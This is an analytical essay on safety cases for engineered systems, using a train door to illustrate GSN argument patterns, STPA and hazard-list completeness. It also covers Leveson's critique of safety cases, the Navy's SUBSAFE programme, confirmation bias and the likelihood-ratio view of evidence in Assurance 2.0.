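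Rushby recommends that every step from claims to a higher claim be deductive, so that doubt enters only where evidence supports a claim. He argues that nobody has a satisfactory way to measure the doubt that an inductive step between claims introduces, and that authors are tempted to compensate by adding extra material just in case. He calls the proposal radical and does not know whether it is feasible for whole systems. It also differs from how most people describe safety arguments. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* traces all the notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on inductive argument in the 1950s. Rushby considers Toulmin's influence unfortunate because Toulmin was interested in disputes over subjects such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises.

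Even if the proposal proves too strict, trying to make a step deductive helps to find missing premises. In one example from the GSN standard, a control system has three hazards, of which the designers have eliminated one and the other two each have a probability below a set limit. The argument concludes that the designers have dealt with all hazards adequately. Rushby labelled this step deductive and then pointed out that it was not, because two hazards might occur together or make each other more likely. The step also needs the premise that no fourth hazard exists.

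### From an unsafe command to a tested design

Gleirscher and Carlan propose a pattern for turning hazard analysis into an argument of this kind. A pattern is a generic argument with blanks for the details of a particular system, and SCSC cautions that authors may have to adjust one to suit their case. Gleirscher and Carlan had noticed that safety arguments tend to be too abstract. For instance, an author might cite an entire fault tree as a single item of evidence without showing which combination of causes a particular design change prevents.

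One pattern for a safety argument has three modules. The first divides the hazards into single failures, which engineers look for with FMEA, and dangerous system-level events, which they look for with FTA and STPA. The second follows the reasoning of the chosen method, so an argument from FTA has a claim for each important minimal cut set, and an argument from STPA has claims about unsafe control actions and their hazards. The third covers the response to each cause, with separate claims that engineers identified the right requirement, changed the design to meet it and verified the result.

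The sliding train, whose door opens because its locked wheels register zero speed, shows how these modules fit together. Suppose the engineers decide to add a radar that measures speed over the ground.

*A safety argument for one unsafe command (original illustration based on Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern)*

- **Claim 1 (hazard).** The design adequately controls the hazard *moving with a door open*. The strategy is to consider every unsafe command that leads to it.
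  - **Claim 1.1 (unsafe control action).** The controller does not give the "open doors" command before the train has stopped. The strategy is to consider every scenario in which it might.
    - **Claim 1.1.1 (cause).** The controller does not give the command when the wheels lock and the train slides.
      - **Claim 1.1.1.1 (safety constraint).** Keeping the door shut unless wheel speed and ground speed are both zero is enough to prevent this. *Evidence:* the STPA record of the scenario and an analysis of the radar's accuracy on wet and leaf-covered track.
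      - **Claim 1.1.1.2 (design change).** The controller gives the command only when the wheel sensor and the radar both read zero. *Evidence:* the relevant section of the design and an inspection of the code.
      - **Claim 1.1.1.3 (verification).** The installed system keeps the door shut until a sliding train has stopped. *Evidence:* the results of 300 braking tests, each with a passenger's request already stored.
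    - **Claim 1.1.2.** The controller does not give the command too early in any other scenario. *Undeveloped.*
  - **Claim 1.2.** The design prevents every other unsafe command that leads to this hazard. *Undeveloped.*

A good hazard log would contain most of the same facts and the links between them. The argument adds a statement of what each fact is meant to establish, so a reviewer can disagree with it. A reviewer of Claim 1.1.1.1, for example, might ask what else could go wrong on a slippery day. Snow can make the rails slippery and also cover the radar, and a careless design might treat a missing signal as zero speed. Both readings would then be zero while the train was moving. The engineers would have to show that the controller treats a missing signal as a fault.

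An author who completed only the branch above would miss another effect of the design change. If the radar fails and keeps indicating movement after a burning train has stopped, the controller will not open the door. That failure belongs under a different hazard, *no way out*, where the author would need to cite the manual release.

The pattern also fits STPA imperfectly. Gleirscher and Carlan suggest reading one of the pattern's claims as a reduction in the probability of accidents. STPA does not calculate probabilities, so that claim would need other evidence. The claim in the illustration is only that the design adequately controls the hazard, and somebody still has to decide what "adequately" means.

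The pattern has had one trial, in the safety analysis course for which Gleirscher and Carlan developed it. Eighteen master's students, in six groups of three, used FTA, FMEA and STPA to analyse the train door, an anti-lock braking system and an air traffic collision avoidance system. They then designed safety measures and wrote arguments, after a tutorial on an early version of the pattern. Four groups were able to use it directly.

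This suggests little more than that trained students can often fill in the pattern's blanks. There was no comparison group of students writing arguments without the pattern, and Gleirscher and Carlan do not report whether the arguments were sound or whether writing them helped anyone find a hazard. With only six groups, one different result would have changed the success rate from 67% to 50% or 83%. They refined the pattern afterwards, so nobody had tested the published version. They call the evaluation preliminary and propose an experiment with professionals.

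### A simpler way to connect GSN and STPA

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, also use a train door but follow the steps of STPA more closely. The lists from each step become the context for a layer of claims. One branch of their argument begins with the hazard of a door closing on someone in the doorway. The unsafe control action is that the controller does not give the "open door" command when someone is there. One possible cause is that the controller's process model does not include the need to open the door in this situation. The resulting requirement is for the controller to give the command when someone is in the doorway and the door is partly open.

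The branch ends with the claim that engineers have implemented and verified this requirement correctly and completely. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave that claim undeveloped because implementation and verification are not part of STPA. Their diagram shows where the requirement came from but gives no reason to believe the door meets it. Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern covers this part better because it has separate claims for the design change and the verification of that change.

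The layers make the argument's assumptions easy to see. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani assume that dealing with the hazards STPA identified will also deal with the accidents they cause, and that the control structure contains what analysts need to identify unsafe control actions. They also assume that identifying and elaborating the causes of an unsafe control action mitigates it. This is wrong as written, because knowing why a controller might fail to open a door does not prevent the failure. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that analysts commonly miss scenarios, causes and requirements. Assumptions in GSN have no supporting argument, so the safety argument does not defend the parts of the analysis that most need it.

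Two of the train door hazards conflict if a train catches fire in a tunnel: a door that opens outside a station, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. An author who argues about each hazard separately could write a convincing branch for each without noticing that the same door cannot satisfy both. The argument therefore needs a claim that it is safe to let the doors open outside a station in an emergency.

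### Is the hazard list complete?

The analysts found the train door's fourth hazard, *a door opens onto the track without an emergency*, only through the table of unsafe commands. If they had stopped before that, their hazard log would contain three hazards, each with causes, controls and test results, and all three entries might be closed. A reader could not learn from the log that a passenger could still step out onto the track. A log records only the hazards that analysts found, so it cannot by itself be evidence that they found them all.

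Authors can easily write an argument that avoids this problem without solving it. The strategy for the factory press covers "all identified operating hazards", so an author could carry it out perfectly after identifying only one. In another of SCSC's examples, the strategy of eliminating all hazards depends on an assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". This makes the reliance on complete identification explicit, but it still leaves the most difficult claim in the argument unsupported.

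Rushby turns the assumption into a claim. In his version of the three-hazard example, whoever writes the argument must state that "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3", describe the hazard analysis as evidence, and explain why the method should have found every hazard. Rushby leaves the explanation as a placeholder, but for a real train it would be a substantial argument of its own.

Rushby describes a proposal by Hawkins and colleagues to divide a safety argument into a risk argument and a confidence argument. The risk argument concerns the system's hazards and how the design controls them. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the claims, inferences and evidence in the risk argument. For example, the claim that a radar prevents the door from opening too early belongs in the risk argument, and the claim that the radar's testers were independent of its designers belongs in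 the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues thought that mixing the two produced "voluminous, rambling" documents in which readers lost the main point. They proposed a black square on a connecting line in the argument diagram to show where a confidence argument applies, and SCSC included this approach in the 2021 edition of the standard.

For the train door, a confidence argument about the hazard list might make four claims, each with evidence from outside the log:

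- The control structure includes everyone who can operate or disable the door. Drivers, conductors and maintenance staff reviewed the diagram, and an analyst watched a night shift isolate a faulty door.
- The analysts were competent and had enough time. Their qualifications and working records support this.
- The list covers the causes of past accidents. The analysts compared it with investigation reports from similar trains.
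- A second team, working separately, found no further hazards. Its own report is the evidence.

A second team can also provide a rough estimate of how much both teams missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first team finds 20 loss scenarios and the second finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found the same proportion of all the scenarios that exist, the total is about

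(20 × 15) / 12 = 25

Together, the teams found 23 different scenarios, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

The calculation assumes that the teams searched independently and that every scenario was equally easy to find. Neither is likely. If both teams studied the same accident reports, they will find the same familiar scenarios and miss many of the same unusual ones. Their lists will overlap more, so the estimate of what they missed will be too low. The fault trees for the door also assumed independence, even though ice could cover both sets of sensors.

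Rushby disagrees with Hawkins and colleagues about where confidence arguments belong. He would allow them only for steps from evidence to a claim. If an author doubts a step from some claims to another, he thinks the author should repair the step instead of adding reasons to trust it. His approach seems better for the hazard list. If analysts have missed a serious hazard, the claim that the system is safe may be false, so the completeness of the list should be a premise of the main argument. Making it a premise does not make it easier to support, because someone still has to judge whether the analysts' experience, the comparison with past accidents and the second team's work are enough.

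### Where arguments break down

The easiest problem to spot is evidence cited in bulk. A reader learns almost nothing from a claim that the door is safe followed by a reference to a 400-page fault tree. SCSC advises authors to cite the exact section that supports a claim and to state directly above the citation what that section establishes. But a separate claim for each of several thousand software tests would also obscure the argument, so SCSC accepts a general reference to the test results in such cases.

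Precise references do not help if the analyses conflict. Wilson and colleagues found "surprising inconsistencies" between the analyses in real safety cases, because engineers passed results from one method to another without a consistent procedure. For the door, the fault tree might include an encoder that the FMEA team had already replaced. An argument that combined the two analyses would then be wrong, even if each was internally correct.

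The notation can also hide a disagreement. Rushby cites work by Patrick Graydon of NASA, who found that people interpret context in GSN in three ways: as a definition, as additional information or as a claim that something is true. Suppose an author attaches "table of unsafe commands" to a strategy as context. Readers may take this to mean only that the author used this table, or that the table is correct and complete, which needs evidence. If the author intends the second meaning and the reviewer assumes the first, nobody checks the table. The 2021 standard still allows a context to be either a reference to information or a statement, and treats a contextual statement as an assertion.

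GSN also lets authors leave out a strategy when they think it is obvious. SCSC points out that there is always a strategy, even if the author doesn't write it down. Rushby worries that readers will then fill in different strategies.

Other arguments fail because the reasoning is bad. Greenwell and colleagues (2006) compiled *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* partly from fallacies they had found in real safety arguments. Their categories include circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. They wrote it for engineers who may have to write or review an argument without training in logic. The real examples show that such mistakes occur in practice, but the paper does not measure how often they lead someone to approve an unsafe system.

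A system can be unsafe even if all its parts are safe, and assuming otherwise is a common mistake. Rushby observes that nobody can show that an aircraft is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Yet SCSC illustrates the "divide and conquer" strategy with almost the same structure, arguing that a system is safe because subsystems A, B and C are each safe. The example is meant only to show how to split a claim, but a reader who copied it would neglect the interfaces, as the Atlas missile programme did. The argument needs at least one more claim, that the subsystems are also safe in combination.

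Rushby found a less obvious gap in the standard's example of a control system. Its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on two others: that the designers have dealt with all the identified hazards, and that the programmers developed the software to an appropriate "integrity level", a grade that determines how rigorous the development must be. The argument doesn't connect the two, because it has no claim about which hazards the software could cause or is supposed to prevent. Rushby had to guess the connection, and he rewrote the argument so that the integrity levels supported the failure rates in the fault trees. The 2021 edition still contains an example with the two integrity levels, and SCSC suggests that readers could reasonably ask whether they are appropriate to the hazards. Readers have to think of that question themselves, because the diagram doesn't show claims that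 its author left out.

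## The case for centring assurance on hazard control

Leveson's remedy for arguments with missing claims is to stop certifying systems on the basis of arguments. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011, she argues that a determined author can always make a case that a system is safe, however dangerous it is. She had taken up the subject while advising the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalled that many people then expected safety cases to solve all the industry's troubles. She read everything she could find about them and wrote a 2011 paper against adopting them in American regulation.

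Her own proposal is spread over that paper, the slides, a book and a later article with John Thomas. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most accidents involving software happen because the requirements were wrong or because parts interacted badly, while every part worked as specified.
2. To prevent such accidents, engineers must look for hazards early and design the system to control them.
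3. An argument that somebody writes after the design is finished cannot make the system safer.
4. A certifier should therefore check that the developers carried out a prescribed hazard analysis and that the system enforces the resulting safety constraints.

Defenders of safety cases can accept the first three statements and still reject the fourth.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas write in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that many software-related accidents, and perhaps most, happened while the software was doing exactly what its designers had specified. They give no count, but they quote Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. In 1996 Hoare admitted that he had been wrong to expect these methods to solve the problems of large safety-critical programs, because the failures nearly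 always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. The aircraft incidents that Rushby described also support this view, since investigators traced them to requirements and not to code.

Leveson's slides describe an analysis of how a new American missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. The analysts found so many ways that the military delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the launch resulted from a case the software did not cover or an obscure coincidence of timing. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, they provide little evidence of how often each kind of accident happens, but they do show that a system can reach the end of development with many such flaws.

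Coding errors may cause few aircraft accidents partly because programmers already work under strict rules such as DO-178C, so relaxing those rules might soon lead to more such accidents. Leveson and Thomas make the narrower claim that stricter programming alone will not correct a bad requirement, which is hard to dispute. For example, software that perfectly implements "open the door when wheel speed is zero" will still open the door on a moving train if the wheels lock and slide.

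All this counts against traditional hazard analysis at least as much as against safety arguments. Leveson and Thomas write that fault trees and FMEA, which date from a time when engineers built systems mostly from hardware, do not apply to software at all, and that engineers need entirely new methods. They give this point as much attention as they give late assurance. They also reject redundancy, formal proof and integrity levels as solutions.

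A project could therefore follow Leveson's advice to do without a safety case, carry out the fault tree analysis its contract requires, and miss the sliding train. Another project could base its safety case on STPA, as Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani did, and find the problem. The evidence about software accidents is relevant to what engineers should look for, but not to whether they should also write down why they think they have found it.

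### Designing the hazard out

Late safety work is often wasted because designers have already made the important choices. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) cites an estimate by Frola and Miller that engineers make 70–80% of the decisions most critical to safety during early concept development. The figure depends on what counts as a decision, so it is best read as a rough judgement. Leveson's description of how late work comes to be wasted is more convincing.

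System engineers choose the architecture while the safety engineers are still analysing it. The system engineers may know that a function is "safety-critical", perhaps with a score attached, but not how it could cause an accident. With only that information, all they can do is make the function more reliable, for instance by adding a spare component, which may do nothing about the actual hazard. By the time the analysis is finished, a major change costs too much. Reviews then become arguments over whether the design is dangerous or the analysis is wrong. Leveson doesn't blame the designers for a lack of concern, because by then they have no other design to offer.

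If the designers of the train learn about sliding wheels while the train is still a sketch, they can specify a radar that measures ground speed and leave room for it under the floor. If they learn about the problem after the factory has built 200 trains, fitting the radar means taking every train out of service. Somebody will suggest a software update that makes the door wait a few seconds instead, even though that delay could endanger passengers in a fire. Leveson and Thomas warn that late checking encourages small patches which people can argue are "safe enough".

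Leveson also argues that early safety work costs no more than late work, and usually less, because it avoids both redesign and unnecessary protection. The Sellafield plant that went through three designs and the six-month delay to the missile defence system are both consistent with this. Neither is a comparison between similar projects, so the size of the saving is unknown.

The two sides agree on all of this. Kelly told the Sellafield story to recommend safety cases, and the American military standard has called for early hazard analysis for decades. Both sides should also accept that early analysis has limits. Engineers cannot analyse a wheel sensor before deciding to use one, so the search for hazards has to continue as the design becomes more detailed and resume whenever the system changes.

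### Whether the argument comes too late

In *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson introduces a July 2020 paper on the limits of safety assurance and GSN by complaining that people put a lot of effort into working out how to assure a system's safety after they have finished designing it. In 2023, she and Thomas wrote that safety "cannot be argued in or assured after the fact".

Leveson's objection, taken literally, applies to every late check. Inspecting a door lock or reviewing the hazard log does not strengthen the lock any more than writing a document does. Such checks are useful because they can keep an unsafe train out of service or send it back to the factory. A certifier has to decide whether people may use the system, even if the designers have done everything right. The objection is much stronger against a company that treats the final argument as its safety programme.

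It also assumes that authors write the argument last. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call this a false premise. They point out that by 2000 Kelly and Peter Bishop had each described methods for developing the case together with the design. Bishop and Robin Bloomfield required the case to develop alongside the design. In 1995, Wilson and colleagues had already proposed a process for integrating safety case work into development.

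Some regulators and operators have the same expectation. Under UK Ministry of Defence guidance, one purpose of a safety case is to demonstrate that any tests or trials under way are safe, which a document produced after the trials could not do. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that offshore operators in Australia produce the case at the design stage and use the initial hazard analysis to modify the design.

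Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that if engineers let hazard analysis guide the design from the start, they create the "safety case" along with it, and the certification argument becomes "trivial", mostly a matter of gathering existing documents. So she objects to arguments partly because of when they are made. But "trivial" overstates the point, because those documents would still not include a reason to believe that the list of hazards was complete.

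Published methods show what authors can do, but practice may differ. Hawkins, one of the three who called the premise false, proposed a new method four years later in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* to address weaknesses in current practice. Among these he listed after-the-fact assurance and safety cases that are merely a paperwork exercise. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a safety case need not be late even though some are. Regulators can help by asking for a first version while the design can still change and refusing to let the project continue without it. They would have to do the same with hazard analysis, which can be just as late.

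### The paperwork objection

In testimony published by MIT after the Deepwater Horizon accident, Leveson described a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend all their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. She cited the official report on the loss of the Nimrod, which blamed safety cases for a culture of "paper safety". Habli and colleagues mention many anecdotal accounts of people who doubt that safety cases are worth their substantial cost, and concede that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits.

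But engineers can produce hazard analyses for show, just as they can arguments. Hazard analysis is Leveson's first example of useless safety work in *Engineering a Safer World*. She describes engineers compiling detailed hazard logs and putting numbers on things that nobody can measure. The numbers always seem to meet the target, and the design doesn't change. She calls this "cosmetic system safety", a term she borrows. A company that wants only a certificate can fill in an STPA table as mechanically as a GSN diagram.

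A better test of any safety document is whether a bad result would change something. If an inspector records a cracked weld and the yard has to redo it, the record passes. If analysts find a new hazard in March and nobody mentions it at the design review in April, they have wasted their time, whatever notation they used. By this test, the paperwork objection is a serious criticism of how organisations behave, but it gives no reason to prefer one document to the other.

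### The submarine programme

Leveson's main example of safety done well is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which relies on an enormous amount of paperwork. The programme began after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a congressional committee what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint failed and sea water flooded the engine room. Spray caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.

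The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance the shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, a rate that implies more than 400 bad joints on board when it sailed.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only the hull's watertightness and the crew's ability to recover from flooding. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the strict rules practical. The Navy draws a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for these two purposes, and certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of everything inside it. After certification, anyone who works inside the boundary must record what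 they disturbed and show that they restored it.

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Leveson defines this as any verifiable statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or words, based on observations, measurements or tests. Typical examples are weld forms and pressure test results, signed by the person who did the work. Without such evidence, the Navy will not certify the work, however well it was done. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments, because they usually cannot be verified.

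Three separate authorities share control:

- Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but they can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
- The technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits the others' compliance.

Shipyards and contractors also audit themselves, and a local Navy authority oversees them. A typical audit team has twenty to thirty people, about 80% from SUBSAFE facilities around the country and the rest from headquarters. Some audits examine the evidence for a single submarine before its sea trials. Others examine a whole organisation, and these audits cover headquarters too.

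### What the submarine record can support

Sullivan counts sixteen submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and Leveson lists fifteen, including *Thresher*. Either figure is about one every three years. From then until Leveson published her book in 2011, the Navy lost one more, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson said in her testimony that the Navy had lost none, but her book describes the *Scorpion* in some detail. The *Scorpion* was not certified because the Navy had postponed its SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul, and on either account no certified submarine has sunk.

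However, the loss of *Scorpion* is weak evidence for SUBSAFE. Leveson says the most likely cause was the explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes, which is outside SUBSAFE's scope, and Sullivan says the programme would not have prevented the loss.

The average of one loss every three years also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Twelve of the fifteen submarines on Leveson's list had sunk by 1944. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or roughly one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2010, but it lost one. This is still a large improvement, but the Navy was also replacing its older submarines with nuclear ones, and the earlier losses include all non-combat accidents, not just floods. SUBSAFE probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, though these figures can't show how much.

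A run of years without a loss also does not prove that the programme was working properly. In the mid-1980s, although no certified submarine had sunk, reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Incidents involving components, and audits by an independent safety office that the Navy had set up in September 1985, revealed the problem. After 1986 the Navy regularly audited whole organisations as well as individual ships.

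Wilkinson objects that submarines are a poor comparison for the oil industry. The Navy runs a few similar designs, whereas offshore facilities range from floating drilling rigs to fixed steel platforms, belong to many companies and are often unique even when they look alike. He argues that the Navy can write detailed rules only because its fleet varies so little. Both Wilkinson and Leveson have a stake in the matter. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore safety case regime and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, while Leveson invented STPA and co-owns a safety engineering company.

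His objection is a good reason not to copy the Navy's technical requirements. It is a weaker reason not to copy the way the Navy divides authority, since an oil company could also forbid project managers to approve cheaper designs on their own, whatever its platforms look like. The auditors' independence would be harder to reproduce among competing companies.

SUBSAFE is also an odd model for a method that centres on hazard analysis. The Navy learned of the danger of flooding from wrecks rather than a systematic search, and a court of inquiry supplied many of the requirements. SUBSAFE's auditors assume that an organisation complies and then try to confirm it, which resembles the habit Leveson criticises in people who write safety cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the auditors test the assumption against physical records and the programme cultivates what its members call "chronic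 uneasiness". But SUBSAFE's record is much better evidence for enforcing known constraints than for any method of finding new ones.

### What a certifier would check

Leveson's slides describe the American military standard, MIL-STD-882, as a way to regulate safety without an argument. The customer chooses which of the standard's tasks to require, and then approves a safety plan written by the developer. The standard prescribes what to do and leaves the method to the developer. A certifier who confirms that the developer did the tasks will know that a hazard analysis exists, but not whether it was any good. Leveson and Thomas make a similar complaint about software standards that require engineers to "identify errors" without explaining how to do it or what is good enough.

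A regulator could prescribe the method too. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a presentation that is also critical of safety cases, recommends civil engineering as a model. A standard for concrete constrains the product and prescribes the analysis, and an inspector can check compliance by measurement. Engineers can trust the standard because experience has confirmed the theory behind it.

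Control software has no comparable theory yet. Leveson and Thomas report that certification standards still rely largely on failure-based methods that are 40 to 60 years old. Regulators have therefore already tried prescribing hazard analysis, and by this account the methods they prescribed miss the most common kind of software accident. Leveson and Thomas favour STPA, but they ask whether other methods could be better and leave open how to certify software-intensive systems in future. If a regulator made STPA compulsory, somebody would still have to judge whether the analysts had drawn the right control structure and considered enough scenarios.

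Fixed rules can also be wrong for a particular installation. Zotov describes an offshore regulation that seemed sensible but was counterproductive, because the available water would have done more good concentrated where it mattered. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives the usual British reason for not relying on prescription alone, which is that the operator understands the system and should therefore identify and manage its risks. This assumes a competent operator, so Wilkinson strongly emphasises the need for a regulator with the skill and standing to challenge what operators submit, and complains that Leveson's paper neglects this.

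Rules do not remove the need for reasons either. Wilkinson observes that a set of rules amounts to a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, which needs evidence as much as any safety case does. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Certification*, adds that when a standard leaves its argument implicit, as DO-178C does, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of evidence serves the standard's purpose. Leveson and Thomas nearly agree when they ask engineers to record a design's rationale and its assumptions about the environment, so that people who later change the system can see what they might break. A safety argument is one way to keep such a record.

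The *Thresher* shipyard had objective evidence about the submarine's joints from 145 test results. Leveson writes that the investigators also looked at what rationale could have justified letting the submarine sail without repairs. An explicit argument would have needed the claim that the other 2,855 joints were sound, and the test results gave strong reason to doubt that. SUBSAFE avoids such arguments in most cases by refusing to certify work that lacks evidence. When engineers already know the right rule, applying it is simpler and harder to abuse than arguing each case. But the Navy also grants waivers for parts that don't meet the requirements, and Sullivan explains that the technical authority must then identify the risks and ensure they are acceptable. The technical authority has to give reasons in those cases because the rule can't settle them.

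## Whether arguing for safety biases the search for hazards

Engineers who write a safety case hope the system will be approved, just as those who ask the Navy for a waiver hope to get one. The critics' strongest objection is that such hopes affect what even honest people find. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read doubtful evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In her 2014 message to safety engineers, Leveson wrote that this bias leads to incorrect safety cases, that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors.

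Suppose an author has to support the claim that a train door stays locked while the train is moving, and nobody has yet thought of a train sliding on wet leaves. The author can truthfully cite the encoder's certificate, a year without incidents on a similar train, and 300 successful braking tests on dry rails. Even a dangerous system works properly most of the time, so such evidence is nearly always plentiful. The author can stop once every claim has some, and the finished diagram will look much the same as if somebody had tried hard to make the door open.

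Defenders of safety cases mostly concede the risk. Habli and colleagues call the criticism credible, and Rushby treats countering the bias as one of the two main problems in evaluating an assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns that claims written early in a project, before any evidence exists, can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" unless somebody reviews them critically and looks for counter-evidence. This complicates the defenders' reply that a case should grow with the design, because an early start lets the case influence the design but also gives the team longer to get used to believing it.

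However, authors also make mistakes because they are rushed, badly trained or short of information, so an incorrect safety case does not prove bias. Leveson's remark does not distinguish between these causes.

### What the experiments found

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, published the best-known experiment in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted, and they announced the rule when they felt sure of it. The rule was that the numbers increased. Six students got it right at the first announcement, 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12, which fitted both that rule and the real one. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed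 the mistake.

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how people read evidence that somebody else has chosen. They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one of which found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods, so that a method that supported deterrence for some students counted against it for others. Each side still found the study it agreed with more convincing. After reading about both studies, both sides reported that their original opinions had grown stronger.

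Neither experiment tested safety engineers, who have relevant training, months to think and colleagues to correct them. Wason's puzzle also differs from their work. His students went wrong because their guesses were too narrow, whereas a safety claim is usually too broad. Engineers might claim that the door stays shut on every journey when it stays shut on most. One test on wet leaves could refute that claim, so the main danger is that engineers will choose easy tests.

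Chris Hobbs, who works on safety at the software company BlackBerry QNX, often tries a version of the puzzle on people in his field. In episode 421 of the podcast *Embedded*, he said that they see 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and offer 12, 14, 16, and that some customers have gone past 40 before anyone tried an awkward number such as 137. He did not say how many people he had tried it on. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation an author uses affects the structure of the argument. Hobbs later cited this experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. Even if it does, a change in an argument's structure does not show that anyone missed a hazard.

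Evidence can also overcome the bias. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, described writing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into an earlier rail accident had recommended the device, and White expected to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that the train was safer with the release disabled or removed. This is one engineer's recollection, and engineers whose bias went uncorrected would have no such story to tell. But it shows that an author can set out to prove safety and end up reporting the opposite.

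### What a piece of evidence is worth

In Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, evidence has to do more than fit the claim. It must also be less likely to turn up if the claim is false. A simple way to express this is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | safe) / P(evidence | unsafe)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence is equally likely either way. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and Jack Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War.

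Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer is 90% confident that the train door is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The reviewer then receives a report that engineers looked for ways the door could open on a moving train and found none. If they considered only ordinary journeys, they might write such a report 95% of the time for a safe door and 90% of the time for an unsafe one. The reviewer's confidence should then be

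(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.905

The report has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that the engineers' job was to make the door open by any means they could think of, and that an unsafe door would survive such a search only 30% of the time. The result is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 0.966

After the hostile search, the chance that the door is unsafe falls from 10% to 3.4%, compared with 9.5% after the friendly search. Both searches could produce the same one-sentence report, "We found no way for the door to open." A reviewer who mistakes the friendly search for the hostile one will estimate the risk at about a third of its actual value.

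An author also cannot easily make up the difference by adding more friendly reports. It would take more than twenty to match the hostile one, even if they were independent, and reports that one team collected for one purpose are unlikely to be independent.

The hostile search provides stronger evidence because it is more likely to raise an alarm if the door is unsafe. On these figures, an unsafe door is fourteen times as likely as a safe one to cause an alarm in the hostile search (70% against 5%), but only twice as likely in the friendly search (10% against 5%). An alarm in the hostile search should therefore lower the reviewer's confidence that the door is safe from 0.90 to about 0.39, while one in the friendly search should lower it only to about 0.82.

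Real projects rarely have such figures, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating them in most cases. They think it is enough to ask the question and answer "low", "medium" or "high". Their example is a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether each test result is correct. The evidence for its soundness is its good performance on the previous version of the system. Without further information, this evidence is worth nothing, however persuasive it seems, because the requirements may have changed since then. If they have, the oracle could have performed just as well on the old version and still be wrong about the new requirements.

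Asking how likely an unsafe door was to pass the tests does not remove the bias by itself. An author who is sure that the door is safe may also be sure that the tests would have caught any problem, and so answer "low". But because the answer is written down, a reviewer can ask for the reasons.

### Arguing the other side

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for weaknesses in an argument as systematically as they search for hazards in a system. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step between them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe three kinds, which the train door can illustrate:

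- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, the door opened during one test while the train was still sliding.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. The device that recorded the tests had a faulty clock.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The 300 tests were genuine, but they all took place on dry rails.

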